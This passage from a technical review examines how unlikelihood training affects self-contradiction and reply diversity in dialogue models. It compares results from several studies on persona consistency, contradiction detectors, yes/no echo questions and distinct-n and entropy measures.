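| Chatbot replies | 84.2% | 69.0–80.0% | 78.7% |

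The detector trained on human-written contradictions was nearly perfect on other human-written replies but little better than guessing on replies from some of the eight chatbots. Training on chatbot replies raised accuracy for all eight. Adding more human-written data did not close the gap. Training on Dialogue NLI, which supplied the labelled examples for the original unlikelihood experiment, gave the lowest average accuracy on chatbot replies, lower even than training on inference data from outside dialogue.

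However, the way the researchers selected the replies exaggerates the gap. They generated 100 candidates from each chatbot for each conversation and used a detector from the DECODE project to pick one that looked contradictory. The harmless replies in the test are therefore often ones that a detector trained on DECODE had wrongly flagged as contradictory, and a new detector trained on the same data is likely to make the same mistakes.

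The right-hand column avoids this problem because its replies come from conversations in which people talked to chatbots and marked the contradictions themselves. On this test, training on chatbot replies beat training on the same amount of DECODE data by only four points, and training on the larger DECODE set did best. Sato and colleagues suggest that DECODE has an advantage because it and the test both contain conversations between people meeting for the first time. The results support training on data that resembles the intended use, but they do not show that chatbot-written data is always better.

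The dataset also says little about today's models. BlenderBot 2 contributed 1,956 contradictions and ChatGPT only 113, about 1% of the total.

These experiments tested detectors, not unlikelihood training, so any benefit to a dialogue model is an inference. The form of the loss gives some reason to expect a benefit, because the penalty almost vanishes for improbable words. Training on a human-written contradiction therefore changes little if the model would hardly ever produce its wording. A contradiction that the model itself produced consists mostly of words to which it gave a high probability, so the penalty can have an effect. This argument is weaker for replies from another chatbot.

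Ambiguous labels could reduce the benefit. The usual loss gives every negative example the same weight, so a reply the three workers disagreed on counts as much as an obvious contradiction. Training on the interview reply, for instance, might discourage the model from mentioning second interviews.

### Can labelled examples cover enough situations?

Li, Kong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mitigating Contradictions in Dialogue Based on Contrastive Learning* that unlikelihood training will not generalise well to other kinds of conversation because labelled contradictions cover too few situations. This objection seems to apply especially to Dialogue NLI, because its triples mostly concern personal facts such as jobs, pets, relatives and tastes.

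Two detector studies suggest indirectly that more examples of the same narrow kind add little. In the table above, a detector trained on 16,046 Dialogue NLI examples was right on 73.6% of the human–chatbot conversations. Nie and colleagues trained a similar detector on the full Dialogue NLI dataset, about 19 times as large, and reached only 75.3%, although the two studies may differ in other details of training. By contrast, nearly doubling the DECODE data raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.9%.

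Li, Kong and colleagues generate their own negative examples to avoid relying on labelled dialogue. They add noise to the dialogue model's internal representation of the conversation so that the model produces a different reply. A classifier trained on MNLI estimates how strongly this reply contradicts the conversation, and reinforcement learning adjusts the noise to make contradictions more likely. The dialogue model then learns to separate its representations of good replies from those of contradictory ones.

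The experiments do not test the objection, because none of the five comparison methods uses unlikelihood training. The proposed method still depends on labelled data, since its classifier learned to recognise contradictions from MNLI. If MNLI lacks a certain kind of contradiction, the classifier may fail to reward it.

A classifier can also provide more labelled examples for unlikelihood training. Adolphs and colleagues trained one on existing labelled examples, used it to label replies generated by their dialogue model, and then trained on those replies with their own contrastive loss. The same labels would work with the unlikelihood penalty. The new examples include mistakes that the model actually makes, some of which no crowdworker thought to write. But the replies still respond to conversations in the original dataset, so covering new situations requires new conversations.

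Classifier errors limit this approach too. Nie and colleagues ran their best detector on every chatbot utterance in their human–chatbot conversations, where contradictions were rare. It found 74% of them, but only 24% of the utterances it flagged were contradictions. Training on those labels would penalise about three harmless replies for every real contradiction. The proportion should be better in conversations that provoke more contradictions, such as those in DECODE. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more contradictions. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the labels limits what training on them can achieve.

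## How much does it reduce contradictions?

After unlikelihood training, models assign much lower probability to ready-made replies that contain contradictions. In replies that the models write themselves, the measured effect ranges from a fall in contradictions of more than 60% to no improvement. These experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used models much weaker than today's.

### Scores for ready-made replies

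Li and colleagues used a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, as their baseline. They trained it on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and then on ConvAI2, a version of Persona-Chat from a 2018 competition. They compared it with a model that also had unlikelihood training on Dialogue NLI.

The comparison covered ready-made replies in both the two-utterance and full-dialogue tasks. In the table, "entailing" replies come from the same conversation as the context, while "triple-entailing" replies share a triple with the context but come from a different conversation.

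| Type of reply | Perplexity, two-utterance task | Perplexity, full-dialogue task |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 12.5 → 248.9 | 35.9 → 63.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 → 39.4 | 45.1 → 40.3 |
| Triple-entailing | 17.5 → 26.6 | 23.3 → 21.5 |
| Entailing | 8.5 → 9.1 | not tested |
| Ordinary ConvAI2 replies | 11.4 → 11.9 | 11.4 → 11.8 |

In the two-utterance task, the average probability of each token in a contradiction fell by a factor of 20. In the full-dialogue task, which is closer to real use, it fell by a factor of only 1.8. The longer context probably makes the task harder, because the model has to find which of a dozen or more sentences the reply contradicts. The baseline also gave contradictions less probability in the full-dialogue task. This fits the idea that word overlap makes contradictions more probable, since a contradiction shares fewer of its words with a long conversation than with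 a single sentence.

Li and colleagues also repeated the test in which a model chooses between a good reply and a contradiction. Random choice would score 50%.

| Good reply in the pair | Good reply preferred, two-utterance task | Good reply preferred, full-dialogue task |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 18% → 78% | 36.8% → 69.8% |
| Triple-entailing | 41% → 85% | 66.5% → 89.0% |
| Entailing | 72% → 96% | not tested |

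The gains are large, but the trained model still ranked a contradiction above a neutral reply in 22% of the pairs in one task and 30% in the other. So many contradictions remained fairly probable, even though their average perplexity was 248.9. For the near-copy about real estate, with "fifteen" in place of "twelve", perplexity rose only to 17.6, well below the average for neutral replies.

### Side effects on good replies

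Unlikelihood training made the model only slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its perplexity on ConvAI2 rose from 11.4 to 11.9, which means it assigned each token of a human reply about 4% less probability on average.

The effect on triple-entailing replies was larger and went in opposite directions in the two tasks. In the two-utterance task, their perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6. This is surprising because the positive training examples included replies of this type, which likelihood training should have made more probable. The most likely explanation is that the penalty on contradictions also made these replies less probable, since Dialogue NLI builds both groups from the same persona facts and they share much of their vocabulary.

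In the full-dialogue task, triple-entailing and neutral replies both became slightly more probable. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. The penalty had a much weaker effect on contradictions in that task, so less of that effect may have spread to other replies.

### What the scores leave open

How often a model contradicts itself depends on the total probability of all the contradictory replies it could give, and the test covers only a few of them. Lowering the probability of those few does not necessarily make contradictions less frequent. For example, a nine-token reply with a perplexity of 12.5 has a probability of about one in seven billion, so the baseline would almost never have written that exact reply. In 2020, Nie and colleagues similarly called the experiment a preliminary study that "did not measure actual generations or contradiction rates".

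The experiment also lacks a control model trained only on the good Dialogue NLI examples, so it does not separate the effect of those examples from the effect of the penalty. *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models* later added this control by setting α to zero and keeping the other training settings the same.

Li and colleagues' figures give some idea of what such a control would have shown. In the two-utterance task, none of the good replies became more probable on average, so the whole improvement came from contradictions becoming less probable. Training on good examples alone is unlikely to lower the probability of contradictions twentyfold, because good replies and contradictions share so many words. The penalty must therefore have caused most of the drop.

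The full-dialogue result is harder to attribute to a single cause. The average loss per token rose by 0.57 for contradictions and fell by 0.11 for neutral replies, so about a sixth of the increase in the gap between them came from neutral replies becoming more probable. Training on good examples could also explain part of the 0.57 rise, if it taught the model to rely more on the persona.

A third weakness is that some of the test labels may be wrong. The test set has exactly 5,500 contradictions and 5,500 neutral pairs, which suggests that Li and colleagues kept the pairs whose labels crowdworkers had failed to confirm. Because the same rules produced the training and test labels, a model could score well by learning those rules, including mistaken ones such as treating any two different jobs as incompatible.

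### Removing the penalty from BoB

In an ablation, Song and colleagues trained BoB, their model with two decoders, with and without the unlikelihood objective to see what the objective contributed. They tested both versions on Persona-Chat and on a large set of conversations from Weibo, a Chinese social network.

One measure is the perplexity of contradictory replies minus that of entailing ones. The other is a rating by five professional annotators, who scored a reply 1 if it was consistent with the persona, 0 if it was unrelated to it, and −1 if it contradicted it.

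| Measure | With unlikelihood | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gap, English | 76.1 | 7.8 |
| Perplexity gap, Chinese | 85.4 | 4.1 |
| Average rating, Persona-Chat | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Average rating, Weibo conversations chosen to involve the persona | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Average rating, random Weibo conversations | 0.01 | −0.06 |

Without the objective, the perplexity gap was a tenth or less of its size with it, but the ratings of generated replies differed much less. Each average rating comes from only 100 replies, so the rise from 0.48 to 0.60 could be partly chance. The average also doesn't show how many replies contradicted the persona and how many ignored it. An average of 0.60 could mean that 60 replies fitted the persona and 40 ignored it, or that 80 fitted it and 20 contradicted it. The rise could therefore come from fewer contradictions, more replies that mention the persona, or both.

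This ambiguity is mostly absent from the random Weibo conversations, because only about 1% of the original human replies concern the persona. An average of −0.06 means that contradictory replies outnumbered consistent ones by about six per hundred replies, and the full model removed this excess. But two simpler versions of BoB, which lacked both the unlikelihood objective and the second decoder, scored −0.01 and 0.01. On this test, the objective may only have corrected a problem that the second decoder introduced.

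It is also unclear what Song and colleagues removed in their ablation. They define their unlikelihood objective to include both the penalty on contradictions and ordinary likelihood training on entailing pairs. If they removed both, their experiment is missing the same control as Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Contradictions in generated replies

Adolphs and colleagues measured the share of a model's own replies that contain a contradiction, which Li and colleagues had not done. In their DECODE experiment, a classifier flagged 20.7% of the baseline's replies as contradictory, but only 7.7% after unlikelihood training, a fall of 63%. In many DECODE conversations, a crowdworker had found something to contradict, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary chat.

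The 13-point difference made by unlikelihood training is too large to be noise between training runs. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, had earlier run the same test on a baseline of the same size and design, and the classifier flagged 23.0% of its replies. These two nearly identical baselines differed by only about two points.

One printed example shows the intended effect. A speaker planning a trip to Las Vegas has just said that he can't wait to gamble. The baseline continues with "I don't really gamble too much", while the unlikelihood model generates a reply about being sure of saving some money. Another example shows a limit of the measure, because the reply makes no sense even though it contradicts nothing the speaker said earlier. After one speaker complains about sitting in traffic, the two agree that flying would be better, and the unlikelihood model adds that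 it would be nice "to take off and land at the same time".

This experiment also lacks a model trained only on DECODE's good replies, so it does not separate the effect of those replies from the effect of the penalty.

### Can the classifier be trusted?

The classifier came from Arora and colleagues, who had trained it on DECODE, the dataset that also supplied the dialogue model's positive and negative examples. They tested its accuracy on other replies that people had written for DECODE. Detectors trained on DECODE are much less accurate on chatbot replies, so this test is weak evidence of how accurately the classifier judges them.

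False alarms are a problem too. Nie and colleagues' results imply that their best detector flagged about one in ten of the chatbot replies that contained no contradiction. That is higher than the unlikelihood model's measured contradiction rate of 7.7%. The two studies used different classifiers and conversations, so the comparison is rough, but many of the flagged replies from both of Adolphs and colleagues' models may have been false alarms. If so, part of the improvement could come from wording that triggers fewer of them.

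Another experiment by Nie and colleagues shows how much an automatic count of contradictions can differ from a human one. They sampled 40 candidate replies from BlenderBot and used their detector to choose one that did not look contradictory.

| How BlenderBot's reply was chosen | Contradictory according to the detector | Contradictory according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | 29.0% | 31.8% |
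| Sampling, then choice by the detector | 1.1% | 25.6% |

The detector's count of contradictions agreed well with people's count until the detector helped to choose the replies. After that, the detector flagged almost no contradictions, while people still found them in a quarter of the replies. The problem is less extreme for Adolphs and colleagues, because their classifier did not choose the unlikelihood model's replies or label its training data. But the model and the classifier were trained on the same labels and could have picked up the same superficial cues, so people would probably have found a smaller improvement than 13 points.

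Some evidence also supports automatic counts. Across a range of chatbots, the average scores from Nie and colleagues' detector correlated with the contradiction rates people found, at 0.81. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but none of this gives reason to doubt that there is one.

### Chats with people

Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, avoided both problems. People judged the replies during live conversations, and the comparison included a model trained on only the good examples. The researchers were building a Korean chatbot to phone older people who live alone. Its role excludes certain statements, such as inviting the user for a walk, because it has no body.

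The training data came from 25,000 conversations generated by a large language model. Crowdworkers marked the first unacceptable reply in each. Those replies became 18,583 negative examples, and the acceptable replies before them became 47,091 positive ones. To test the chatbot, crowdworkers chatted with each version and pressed a button whenever a reply was unacceptable.

| Version | Replies tested | All faults | Wrong persona | Reply does not make sense |
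|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and an example only | 985 | 35.83% | 6.24% | 16.05% |
| Likelihood training on good replies | 1,291 | 4.72% | 0.76% | 3.55% |
| The same, plus the unlikelihood penalty | 1,497 | 3.82% | 0.23% | 3.29% |

Training on good replies removed most of the faults, and the penalty then removed about a fifth of the rest. The penalty had a stronger effect on replies that broke the persona, the fault closest to a contradiction. These fell by about 70%, but only from about ten replies to three or four, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller. The results have no separate category for contradictions of the chatbot's own earlier statements. These probably count as replies that do not make sense, and the number of those hardly changed.

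Bae and colleagues also measured perplexity, so their results can be compared with the earlier experiments. The penalty raised the perplexity of negative examples from 2.47 to 46.70, a 19-fold increase that almost matches the one in Li and colleagues' two-utterance task. But in live conversation, the overall fault rate fell by less than one percentage point. The perplexity of good replies also rose, from 2.07 to 2.48. Both models had trained on the same good replies, so this worsening comes from the penalty itself.

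The only live test that found no benefit was in the fantasy game of Shuster and colleagues. Penalising every flagged word increased the share of replies that people judged to contain a mistaken identity, and the share of conversations with at least one such mistake rose from 35.1% to 43.0%. But a classifier of the kind used to flag the words rated the same model slightly better than the baseline, with 88.1% of replies in character compared with 87.6%.

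The two live studies differ in ways that could explain their opposite results. Bae and colleagues used negative examples chosen by people, while Shuster and colleagues used ones chosen by a classifier. The Korean chatbot also has one fixed role, so the penalty can work by making some sentences improbable in every conversation. A model that plays hundreds of characters instead has to learn when a sentence is wrong, because "I am a thief" is a mistake for the guest but correct for the thief. Most contradictions depend on context in this way, so the Korean result probably overstates how well the penalty would reduce them.

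The conversations in the Korean study were also short, averaging about 18 turns. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that newer models still kept to an assigned persona less closely as a dialogue went on. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this drift by training over several turns, whereas unlikelihood training penalises one labelled reply at a time.

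## Does it narrow the range of responses?

Unlikelihood training against contradictions is meant to narrow the range of replies in one respect. A speaker who has two dogs should no longer answer "I've never had a pet", and losing that answer is harmless. The training does harm if the model also loses replies that are consistent with having two dogs, such as "a beagle and a poodle" or "yes, but they live with my parents". A model could lose so many of these that it never contradicted itself but gave everyone much the same answer. Most of the usual measures of diversity do not distinguish the loss of contradictions from the loss of consistent replies.

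### What the measures detect

Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, found more than 100 names for diversity measures in 188 papers. One of the most widely used is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of replies divided by the total number of words or sequences. Distinct-1 counts single words and distinct-2 counts pairs. Entropy also takes account of how often each sequence occurs:

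$$H = -\sum_{g} r(g) \log r(g)$$

Here $r(g)$ is the share of sequences in the replies that are copies of $g$. Entropy is low when a few phrases make up most of the output, even if the model also uses hundreds of other phrases once each.

Certainty and Variety come from *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, a 2022 study by Shiki Sato and colleagues. Certainty is the share of n-best lists that contain at least one noncontradictory reply. Variety is the average share of noncontradictory replies in those lists. Despite its name, Variety does not depend on how much the replies differ in wording.

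The invented lists below show how the four measures can give conflicting results. Each list has four candidate replies to the question "Any pets?" for the speaker who has two dogs.

| Candidate replies | Certainty | Variety | Distinct-1 | Entropy of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes two dogs", "two dogs actually", "no pets", "none sorry" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.03 |
| "yes two dogs", "two dogs actually", "a beagle and a poodle", "just my old hounds" | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 2.43 |
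| "yes two dogs", four times | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| "no pets", "none sorry", "never had one", "just a cat" | 0 | undefined | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Training that turned the first list into the second would have removed the contradictions without losing any good replies, while training that turned it into the third would also have removed a good reply. Variety rises from 0.5 to 1 in both cases. Distinct-1 and entropy detect the repetition in the third list, but they also give high scores to the last list, in which every reply is a contradiction. A direct test of whether training narrows the range of good replies would therefore measure diversity among the consistent replies alone.

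Another flaw of distinct-n is that it falls as the amount of text grows, because common words recur. In the Korean data of Bae and colleagues, the 250 example conversations contain 11,341 different words and have a distinct-1 of 0.32. The 25,000 conversations they generated from those examples contain 187,018 different words but have a distinct-1 of 0.04. Comparisons are fair only between similar amounts of text, and a model whose replies became shorter could score higher without using any new words.

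More diversity is also not always better. Estève and colleagues cite work arguing that factual questions need precise, predictable answers, while storytelling needs surprise. A question about something the speaker has just said is closer to a factual question, and the most detailed test of unlikelihood training and n-best lists uses only questions of this type.

### Ten answers to a yes/no question

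The 2022 study used echo questions, in which one speaker checks what the other has just said. The researchers built them from sentence pairs in MNLI, the inference dataset that BoB also used. The first sentence became the chatbot's previous statement, such as "Yeah I'm in North Carolina." A few rules turned the second sentence into a question. If the second sentence followed from the first, it became a confirmation question ("Are you in North Carolina?"), which the chatbot should answer with yes. If it contradicted the first, it became a refutation question ("Aren't you in South Carolina?"), which the chatbot should answer with no. The test had 2,000 questions of each kind.

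The chatbot, a version of BlenderBot called Blender 3B, used beam search to produce ten candidate replies to each question. A classifier then labeled each reply as meaning yes or no.

For training, the researchers made 8,000 similar questions from other MNLI pairs and held back a tenth of them for validation. Each question came with a good answer ("Yes, I'm in North Carolina.") and a contradictory one ("No, I'm in South Carolina."). They trained the model with the mixing weight α at 0, 1 and 10. When α is 0, the model gets only likelihood training on the good answers, which provides a control that Li and colleagues did not have.

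In the table, the first figure in each cell is for confirmation questions and the second for refutation questions.

| Model | Certainty | Variety | Share of all candidates that are noncontradictory | Lists with no noncontradictory reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.856 / 0.768 | 0.824 / 0.737 | 0.705 / 0.566 | 14.4% / 23.2% |
| α = 0 | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.406 / 0.759 | 0.406 / 0.756 | 0% / 0.4% |
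| α = 1 | 0.943 / 0.900 | 0.920 / 0.938 | 0.868 / 0.844 | 5.7% / 10.0% |
| α = 10 | 0.910 / 0.937 | 0.969 / 0.968 | 0.882 / 0.907 | 9.0% / 6.3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Variety excludes lists in which every reply is a contradiction, so multiplying it by Certainty gives the share of noncontradictory replies among all candidates. On confirmation questions, the penalty raised this share from 41% to 88%, but it raised the proportion of lists containing only contradictions from zero to 9%. A filter that removes contradictions cannot help with those questions, because it would leave no replies.

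At α = 10, about 12% of the candidate responses to confirmation questions were contradictory, and three quarters of these were in lists where all ten candidates were contradictory. Such lists would almost never have occurred if the contradictions had been scattered at random. For most questions, nearly all of the model's candidates gave the same answer, either yes or no.

The high Certainty at α = 0 is weak evidence that the model avoided contradictions, because a program that ignored the conversation and chose yes or no at random for each candidate would have a Certainty of 0.999 and a Variety of 0.5. The likelihood-trained model was not much better. Averaged over the two kinds of question, 58% of its candidates were noncontradictory, and it leaned towards "no" whichever answer was right. Much of what the penalty removed was therefore indecision between yes and no. Certainty fell because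 the model, once decisive, gave only contradictory candidates for 9% of confirmation questions and 6% of refutation questions.

### Which model is better with a filter?

A chatbot that picks one of its ten candidate responses at random would contradict itself on confirmation questions 59% of the time at α = 0 and 12% of the time at α = 10. With a perfect filter, it would contradict itself 0% of the time at α = 0 and 9% of the time at α = 10.

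Real filters are somewhere in between. Nie and colleagues' best detector found 74% of the contradictions in conversations between people and chatbots. If a filter did equally well here and never removed a good reply, the likelihood-trained model would still contradict itself on about 28% of confirmation questions, compared with 10% for the model trained at α = 10. On refutation questions, the rates would be 8% and 7%. The filter would have to catch about 93% of contradictions before the likelihood-trained model did better on confirmation questions. These estimates are rough because they assume that every list with at least one good reply has the average mix of good and bad replies.

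Longer candidate lists might recover some of the lost Certainty. The researchers increased the number of candidates from ten to forty for DialoGPT 345M, a smaller chatbot without unlikelihood training. Certainty on refutation questions rose from 0.917 to 1.0, while Variety fell from 0.669 to 0.58. They did not try longer lists with the penalised model.

Sato and colleagues (2022) reasonably read their results as progress. Both models trained with the penalty had higher Certainty and higher Variety than the original Blender 3B with beam search. Two other ways to produce a list, nucleus sampling and diverse beam search, which favors candidates that differ from each other, raised Certainty to at least 0.98. But on refutation questions their Variety fell below 0.5, so more than half of the candidates in a typical list were contradictory. Only unlikelihood training improved both measures on both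 kinds of question.

The comparison with the original model does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the original had not been trained on questions of this form. The researchers call the comparison between α = 0 and the higher values the fair one. In that comparison, Variety rose and Certainty fell. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each value of α, which may explain why the share of refutation lists with no good reply rose to 10.0% at α = 1 and then fell to 6.3% at α = 10.

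### What the yes/no test leaves out

The researchers dropped a question's list of ten candidate replies if the classifier found even one that was not a clear yes or no. On confirmation questions, this removed 4% of the lists at α = 0 and 17% at α = 10. Replies that amount to "I am not sure" count as unclear, so the penalty may have made evasive answers more common. That would reduce diversity if the model evaded many questions in the same way, but the researchers do not describe these replies. Because an unclear reply contradicts nothing, the dropped lists could be counted as having a noncontradictory reply. The proportion of lists without one at α = 10 would then fall only from 9.0% to 7.4%.

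A Variety of 0.97 is not a precise figure because the classifier makes errors. In a check against human labels, it correctly labeled 92% of the replies it could classify. It had the most trouble with replies that contradicted themselves. In one example, the speaker had said that buying a house was the last thing they wanted. Asked whether they had been desperate to buy one, the chatbot replied, "No, I just wanted to buy a house." The classifier counted this as noncontradictory because of the "No".

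A more basic limitation is that each question has one right answer. If that answer is yes, a list of ten yeses is ideal, and the training is meant to remove every "no". The training answers all follow one pattern, a yes or no followed by a short statement. The test did not measure wording, so ten copies of "Yes, I'm in North Carolina" would have the same Variety as ten different ways of confirming it. The question "What did you do at the weekend?" has thousands of consistent answers. The penalty could remove most of them without changing Certainty or Variety, as long as at least one remained and contradictions did not become more common.

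### Wording with and without the penalty

BoB, the persona model with two decoders, provides some evidence about variety of wording. Song and colleagues reported that it scored 8.40% on distinct-1 and 36.08% on distinct-2 on Persona-Chat, compared with 7.29% and 28.12% for a fine-tuned GPT-2. But the two models differ in much more than unlikelihood training, and the paper gives no distinct-n figures for BoB without it.

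*A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024), which develops BoB further, fills this gap by comparing models with and without the unlikelihood objective. It does this for two designs, the original built from the language model BERT and another built from GPT.

| Measure | BERT, with | BERT, without | GPT, with | GPT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of distinct-1 and distinct-2 | 22.24% | 17.89% | 22.35% | 18.53% |
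| Replies that contradict the persona | 9% | 16% | 13% | 20% |
| Replies unrelated to the persona | 22% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Informativeness, rated from 1 to 5 | 4.03 | 3.50 | 4.10 | 3.61 |

In both designs, replies were more diverse and contained fewer contradictions with the unlikelihood objective. Annotators rated them about half a point more informative, and the share of replies unrelated to the persona rose only slightly, so there is no sign that the models avoided contradictions by giving empty answers. With only 100 rated replies per model, chance may explain part of these differences.

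BoB's average consistency rating was higher with the unlikelihood objective because seven fewer replies in a hundred contradicted the persona and five more agreed with it.

The gain in diversity should not be credited to the penalty, because the unlikelihood objective also includes likelihood training on entailing pairs from MNLI. Models trained without the objective apparently did not see that text, which is a plausible source of new words and phrases. *A Stack-Propagation Framework* reports that a separate filter trained on MNLI left distinct-n almost unchanged, and attributes this to the dialogue model missing the chance to learn diverse expressions from the additional data. Song and colleagues likewise attribute BoB's gains in fluency and informativeness mainly to the inference data.

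Another experiment, which kept the penalty but replaced MNLI with dialogue datasets, also suggests that the data matter. Each cell in this table gives the figure for the BERT design first, then the one for the GPT design.

| Source of the labelled pairs | Average of distinct-1 and distinct-2 | Contradictory replies, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 22.24% / 22.35% | 11% / 14% |
| Dialogue NLI | 20.31% / 21.07% | 9% / 10% |
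| DECODE | 21.65% / 21.98% | 7% / 8% |

The dialogue datasets reduced contradictions further but also made the wording less diverse. *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* attributes the lower diversity to the datasets' limited size and range of patterns. All six models were trained with the unlikelihood objective, so this trade-off comes from the choice of dataset. The drop in diversity is also small, and even the lowest diversity score, 20.31%, is above the 17.89% of the BERT model trained without the objective.

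The distinct-n figures are also limited because they measure diversity across the whole test set. A model could use a wide vocabulary across thousands of conversations and still give the same reply each time it is sampled on any one of them.

Other experiments on contradictions provide even less evidence. Li and colleagues report no measure of diversity for their contradiction model, and Bae and colleagues report none that compares their Korean chatbot with and without the penalty. Crowdworkers did judge 77.5% of the replies from Bae and colleagues' final system to be specific to the conversation, compared with 83.0% for people playing the same role. A chatbot that uses unlikelihood training can therefore still give mostly specific replies. But the system took most of its replies from a stock of ready-made sentences. The generator with unlikelihood training wrote only about 36% of the replies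 in an earlier round of chats, so it may have contributed little to this result.

No study seems to have directly tested how the penalty affects the diversity of consistent replies. Such a test would train models on the same good replies, with and without the penalty, and compare how varied each model's noncontradictory replies to open questions are.

### When the same loss widens the vocabulary

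Unlikelihood training can also make wording more diverse, if the words it penalises are the ones a model overuses. Li and colleagues tried this on ConvAI2, in the same paper as their contradiction experiment. During training, they kept a running count of the words in the model's output and compared each word's share, $p_{\text{model}}(c)$, with its share in human text, $p_*(c)$. They penalised a word only if the model used it more than people did, with the weight

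$$\beta(c) = p_{\text{model}}(c) \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(c)}{p_*(c)}$$

The weight depends on both the size of the excess and how common the word is in the model's output. If the model uses two words twice as often as people do, a word that makes up 5% of its output gets a larger penalty than one that makes up 0.1%.

To measure the effect, the researchers sorted words into four classes by how often people use them. The most frequent class accounts for 40% of human usage, and the next three account for 30%, 20% and 10%.

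| Source of the replies | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Likelihood training | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| α = 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 | 0.174 |

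At the largest α, frequent words fell from 49.1% of the output to 39.9%, almost exactly the human share. Most of the difference went to words of medium frequency, which became more common than in human text. The rarest words hardly recovered, and at α = 10 they became less common than before. Perplexity and F1 also worsened, with perplexity rising from 11.4 to 14.4 and F1, which measures overlap with human replies, falling by about an eighth.

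Crowdworkers nevertheless preferred the model with unlikelihood training to the baseline at both values of α that Li and colleagues tested. The researchers collected conversations with the models and asked the crowdworkers which model they would rather talk to for a long time.

So a penalty on word probabilities does not always narrow a model's output. The effect depends on which words it penalises. In the vocabulary experiment, the training algorithm compares the model's word use with human text and penalises only overuse. The contradiction loss makes no such comparison and penalises every word in the labelled contradictions, whether the model overuses or underuses it.

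### A less favourable result

The vocabulary penalty did worse in a later test. In *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) compared it with their own method on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, and on film subtitles. They used far less training data than the earlier experiment, with 68,000 exchanges from DailyDialog and 200,000 from the subtitles.

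| Measure | DailyDialog, likelihood → unlikelihood | Subtitles, likelihood → unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.0089 → 0.0062 | 0.0020 → 0.0015 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.0313 → 0.0319 | 0.0071 → 0.0060 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.0576 → 0.0882 | 0.0147 → 0.0151 |
| Share of low-frequency words | 10.2% → 7.5% | 2.2% → 1.8% |
| BLEU-3, overlap with human replies | 0.384 → 0.228 | 0.355 → 0.303 |

On DailyDialog, diversity fell or rose depending on the measure. Relative to the length of its output, the penalised model used fewer different words but about 50% more different three-word sequences (distinct-3).

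Many of the new combinations were probably bad. Human judges compared replies from Li, Feng and colleagues' method with those of the other models on DailyDialog. They rated this method's replies more fluent than the unlikelihood model's in 92.7% of cases and less fluent in none. The method was only slightly ahead of the likelihood-trained model on fluency, winning 14.7% of comparisons and losing 9.3%, with the rest tied. Together, these results imply that the vocabulary penalty had made the unlikelihood model's replies much less fluent.

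The researchers also noticed that earlier forms of negative training missed some generic replies because they ended in a string of rare, meaningless words. These endings raise distinct-n scores, which is another reason to check a rise in diversity against human judgement.

The paper proposes its own competing method, so its unlikelihood baseline may have been tuned less carefully than Li and colleagues' model. The smaller training set could also explain part of the damage. Even so, the vocabulary gain from the earlier experiment does not seem to carry over reliably to other models and data.

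### Penalising "I don't know"

He and Glass targeted empty replies with the related loss that they also applied to hostile ones. Their main measure was the most common reply's share of all replies. With greedy decoding, a likelihood-trained model gave the same reply to 37.4% of the test inputs from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. The most common human reply accounted for 10.0%.

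During training, they tracked how often the model produced each reply. Whenever one reply exceeded a set share of the model's replies, such as 1%, they made it less probable and a human reply from the training data more probable.

| Data | Most common reply, before → after (people) | Entropy of three-word sequences, before → after (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 37.4% → 9.8% (10.0%) | 2.42 → 6.03 (9.65) |
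| Film subtitles | 20% → 0.6% (0.47%) | 4.59 → 8.13 (10.98) |
| Ubuntu support chat | 4.4% → 1.3% (1.1%) | 5.92 → 7.55 (11.32) |

On all three datasets, the most common reply became about as rare as in human conversation, but entropy remained well below the human level, meaning that the models still used a much smaller range of phrases than people do. To check whether quality had suffered, He and Glass asked people to choose between individual replies from before and after this training. On Switchboard, the judges preferred the new reply in 36.4% of cases and the old one in 18.3%, and rated the rest as ties.

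Every penalised reply ends with the marker that stops generation, so the model at first learned not to stop and produced long, ungrammatical sentences. Reducing the penalty on that marker to a tenth fixed the problem, but removing the penalty altogether made replies extremely short. If the threshold was too low, replies again became too long or ungrammatical. Some of the new replies had nothing to do with what the other person had said.

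These results show that a penalty can counteract blandness, but the replies it made less common were the bland ones. He and Glass's experiment on hostile replies is a closer comparison for contradictions, because it penalized specific unwanted content and did not aim to increase diversity. The penalty suppressed the hostile replies but barely changed the model's replies to ordinary inputs, where the ten best beam-search candidates before and after training overlapped by more than 90%.

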